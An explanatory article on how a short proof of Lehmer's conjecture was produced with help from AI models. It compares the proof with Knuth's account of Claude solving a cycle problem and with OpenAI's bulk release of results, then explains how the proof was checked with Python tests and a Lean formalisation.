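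Better models may explain why the September attempt succeeded after the March attempt failed, but other conditions had changed too. By September there was half a year of experience with the problem, a different person asked the question, and the brief called for new representations. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and Verhoeff had already used Fable 5.1 on the long route. Opus 5.5 may still be much better at this kind of mathematics, or the new brief may have made much of the difference. Giving the September brief to the older models, and the bare problem to Opus 5.5, would help separate the two explanations.

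### Knuth's account of another Claude session

Seven months before the short proof, an older Claude model solved a different problem about Hamiltonian cycles. Knuth describes the session almost step by step in *Claude's Cycles* (2026).

The problem came up while Knuth was writing a future part of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a network of m³ points, each a triple of numbers from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way links lead out of every point, each raising a different one of the three numbers by 1, with 0 following m − 1. The task is to divide all the links among three Hamiltonian cycles, for every m greater than 2. For m = 3, this means sorting 81 links into three cycles of 27.

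Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for m from 4 to 16. Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Knuth's words. The model tried simple formulas, exhaustive searches and random searches. In exploration 15, it sorted the points into layers by the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, so that every link leads from one layer to the next. This did not immediately solve the problem, and after exploration 25 the model concluded that random search could find individual solutions but no general construction.

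In exploration 31, about an hour after the start, the model produced a program that worked for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Stappers tested it for every odd m up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m. Knuth also found that the model's solution is one of 760 of the same general kind.

A new way of dividing the network was decisive in Knuth's problem, as it was in the Lehmer proof. Opus 4.6 found a construction for Knuth's problem and left the general proof to Knuth. Opus 5.5 produced both the construction and the proof for Lehmer's problem. Knuth had worked on his problem for several weeks, while Lehmer's had been open for sixty years.

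Opus 4.6 also needed more supervision. Stappers had to restart it after errors, which lost some of its search results, and repeatedly remind it to record its progress. When he asked it to continue with even values of m, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. The even case was still open in Knuth's revision of 2 March.

Knuth's note is more informative about autonomy than Verhoeff's shorter account, although the session it describes was less autonomous, because it records which steps came from the model, which attempts failed, and where a person stepped in. Both stories became public because they ended in success, so we can't use them to estimate how often a model would solve an open problem if somebody simply asked.

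### The mass release of proofs that week

On 6 October, two days before the university's announcement, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems, but Lehmer's conjecture was not among them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the results came from an internal model, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Verhoeff had used publicly available models.

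This release does have a known success rate, as *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. That leaves less room for human steering than six months of joint work does, though OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

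Verhoeff, a mathematician, recognised almost nothing on OpenAI's list of results, called it "truly esoteric", and questioned how so many results advance mathematics. Verhoeff had also heard that the write-ups were not very accessible. Leech and colleagues consider the results more important than Verhoeff does, and place at least three at the level of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, and money for workshops and conferences where people can study major results produced by AI.

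Verhoeff considers the change more fundamental than the arrival of pocket calculators in the 1970s or of computer algebra, software that manipulates formulas, in the 1980s. Verhoeff wants mathematicians in Eindhoven and elsewhere to rethink how they teach and do research, and warns that they must not just wait to see what happens.

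## How the proof was checked by computer

Verhoeff published the short proof with two computer checks. A Python package called nswap builds the cycles for particular signatures and tests them on the networks. A second version of the proof, written in Lean 4, covers all signatures.

### Testing the cycles on small rows

The nswap package has about 5,400 lines of code, plus about 3,800 lines of tests. It builds each cycle by following the proof's rules exactly, never by searching. In a small network, a search could find a cycle even if the rules were wrong, so finding one would be weak evidence that the proof is correct. One test for two-colour rows blocks all the search routines before the program starts.

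The tests compute the non-stutter graph separately, from the definition. They list all the arrangements of a signature, remove the stutters, and find which of the rest are one neighbour swap apart. They then check that the cycle visits every non-stutter exactly once and that each step is a neighbour swap. A cycle that passes proves that one exists for that signature, whether or not the general proof is right.

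The main run covers the complete construction:

| Odd colours | Signatures tested |
|---|---|
| None | 66 |
| One | 40 |
| Two or more | 104 |
| Total | 210 |

The cycles for these signatures contain a total of 531,918 arrangements, and the run takes 4.1 seconds. The largest network, for signature (4,2,2,2), contains 18,840 of the signature's 18,900 arrangements, leaving out the 60 stutters. The program also has to recognise the exceptional signatures, which have no cycle, and it correctly rejected all 81 in the run.

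The 210 signatures include reorderings and repeats. Without these, there are 115. For three colours and up to nine dancers, the run includes every order of the list, such as (4,2,3) and (2,3,4). The order doesn't change the network, but it can affect the program, because several of the proof's rules treat the lowest-numbered colours differently. We also get the total of 531,918 only if we count each two-colour signature twice.

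Other tests check individual steps of the proof. For every row of even length with up to ten dancers, they confirm that the swaps chosen by Lemma 18 share no arrangement and join the hypercubes in a tree. They also run the construction for one odd colour on every such signature with up to nine dancers. These include (2,2,2,2,1), which has 22,680 arrangements, more than the main run's limit of 20,000. The special construction for (2j,2,1) passes its tests up to (12,2,1), a row of 15 dancers.

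Stachowiak's construction has its own tests, because the new proof relies on the 1992 theorem. They cover 289 signatures with at least two odd colours, and the resulting cycles contain 1,575,778 arrangements. Further tests check the 1992 paper lemma by lemma. The test for Lemma 10, for example, covers 689 places where two neighbouring pieces meet and confirms that the gluing works at one end of the row or the other. An exhaustive search also confirms that (2,1,1) and (4,1,1) have no Hamiltonian cycle. The tests of Stachowiak's construction take 274 seconds in total.

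Tests like these can expose a wrong rule quickly. For instance, if the descent stitches used the lower-numbered colour instead of the higher one, the program would already fail at signature (2,2,2).

A rule can work for every short row and fail for a longer one. Lehmer's procedure for building the paths fails only for rows of more than seven items, so tests on shorter rows would not have revealed the problem. Testing also soon becomes impractical as rows get longer. Sixteen items in eight colours, two of each, have about 82 billion arrangements. No set of tests can cover every case, because there are infinitely many signatures (lists of how many items have each colour).

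### Producing a list for a given row

A choreographer or programmer can use the same construction to produce a list. For a row with only even colours, a table can record the arrangements before and after each non-stutter on its cycle.

1. Choose the stitches and the hypercube cycles as in the proof, and enter these cycles in the table.
2. For each stitch, replace the two links it removes with the two it adds. This changes one neighbour of each of its four arrangements.
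3. Start at any non-stutter and follow the table until the cycle closes, adding a detour to each stutter.

For signature (4,2), for example, the rung stitch replaces 001010 with 010001 as a neighbour of 001001.

If exactly one colour appears an odd number of times, we must first build the cycles for the blocks that end in the other colours, because the remaining block's cycle must contain links that match them. With two or more such colours, Stachowiak's construction produces the list without stutters.

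Verhoeff states no bound on the time needed per arrangement. The main run averages about eight microseconds per arrangement, including the checks, but this was measured on small rows and may not hold for longer ones. The table also needs an entry for every non-stutter, so its size grows as fast as the list. When there are only two colours, both odd, Hough and Ruskey's program needs only storage proportional to the length of the row.

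If all the colours are even, we could probably avoid storing the whole table. Whether a stitch removes a particular rung depends on the front part of the arrangement, and a program could use Lemma 18 to work this out one domino at a time when it reaches that arrangement.

The nswap package accompanies the 2026 paper and needs only Python 3.11 or later. Opperman's older public code is also useful for some rows. According to *Source code for core.stachowiak*, one of its programs takes a signature, applies Stachowiak's theorems, and reports whether the result is a path or a cycle. The program can also print the arrangements in order. For rows with three or more colours, each appearing an even number of times, *core package* describes a function that generates the separate cycles from Verhoeff's 2017 work.

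### What Lean checks

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. Proofs in Lean can use results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, without proving them again.

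Unlike the Python tests, a Lean theorem can cover every signature. The kernel checks the argument that covers them all instead of going through them one by one. For Lemma 18, it checks the case of a single domino and then the step from each number of dominoes to the next, which together prove the lemma for rows of any even length.

The Lean version has three layers.

| Layer | Lines, approximately | What it proves | What it assumes |
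|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercubes | 10,800 | The cycles for no odd colour and for one | Cycles for rows with exactly two odd colours and at least three colours in all, apart from the exceptions |
| Stachowiak's theorem | 8,300 | The results of the 1992 paper | A path for rows with two colours, both odd |
| Bridges and preliminaries | 18,700 | The path for two odd colours, and the connections between the layers | Nothing further |

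The theorems in the first two layers state their assumptions explicitly, in the form "if these rows have cycles, then those rows do too". The third layer proves that every row with two colours, each appearing an odd number of times, has a Hamiltonian path. This proves the assumption in the Stachowiak layer, whose theorem then supplies the cycles that the hypercube layer needs. The final theorem therefore makes neither assumption.

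The first two layers also describe rows and networks differently, so a theorem about cycles in one layer can't be used in the other until we know that the cycles are the same in both. The third layer proves that the definitions agree on the arrangements, links, stutters and cycles. It also contains the count of even and odd arrangements, Verhoeff's 2017 reduction, and a slightly stronger result on the distance between stutters than the one we needed earlier. Two stutters are always a multiple of four swaps apart, because each pair of doubles that changes order contributes four.

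The Lean version has about 37,700 lines (IO+ gives about 35,000), compared with more than 100,000 for the first proof. Stachowiak's theorem and the third layer account for more than two thirds of the new version's lines, so the hypercube argument itself is short even in Lean. For comparison, Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at about 500,000 lines.

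### Missing proofs and axioms

In an unfinished Lean proof, the author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part. Lean then gives a warning but treats that part as proved. Verhoeff's finished version contains no "sorry".

Lean can also list the axioms behind a theorem, meaning the principles it uses without proof. The list includes axioms used in any earlier result on which the theorem depends, so a forgotten "sorry" would show up there. For the main theorem, there are exactly three:

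- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- **Choice:** we can pick a member of any collection that isn't empty, even without a rule for deciding which.
- **Quotient soundness:** if we group objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the new collection. If we group arrangements by skeleton, for example, all the arrangements in a hypercube become a single object.

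The Lean Language Reference, the official manual, describes these three axioms as important parts of how mathematics is done in Lean. None of them is about arrangements of colours, so the proof doesn't assume any fact about Lehmer's problem.

### Checking that it is the right theorem

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one we intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. A reader still has to compare the formal definitions with the problem.

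Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that allows all natural numbers is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

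If the theorem failed to exclude an exceptional signature such as (3,2), it would be false and the proof could not be completed. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof can still succeed. For example, if the definition of a link allowed swaps between any two dancers, the network would have many more links and cycles would be easier to find.

For Lehmer's problem, a reader needs to compare only the definitions of an arrangement, a link, a stutter and a Hamiltonian cycle, and the list of exceptions. Some theorems are much harder to check this way. For the classification of finite simple groups, Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions.

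The main Lean theorem is Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture, not Lehmer's original one. The Lean version also includes the 2017 reduction and the paths for the exceptional signatures, so a reader should check their statements and the definition of a Lehmer walk too.

A correct Lean theorem also doesn't guarantee that every sentence of the written proof is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a formal proof can pass without following the text it was translated from. Verhoeff's theorem, for example, is correct despite the slip about rung stitches in the paper. To help readers compare the text with the formal proof, each package includes a guide that links every mathematical statement to its Lean counterpart and shows whether the formal version is complete.

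Anyone can repeat the Lean check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) shows how thorough such a check can be. Dozens of people compiled a larger proof, 17 million lines long, within about a day of its release. They put the statement in a separate file, used two programs to confirm that it matched the theorem proved, and ran the proof through several independently written kernels.

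Using several kernels guards against mistakes in Lean itself. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes one that let a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture pass. The developers fixed it in July 2026.

Verhoeff's version uses Lean 4.28.0, which predates that fix, and is being updated to the current Lean version. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), a single command in Lean 4.35.0 can recheck a whole proof with the official kernel and four others.
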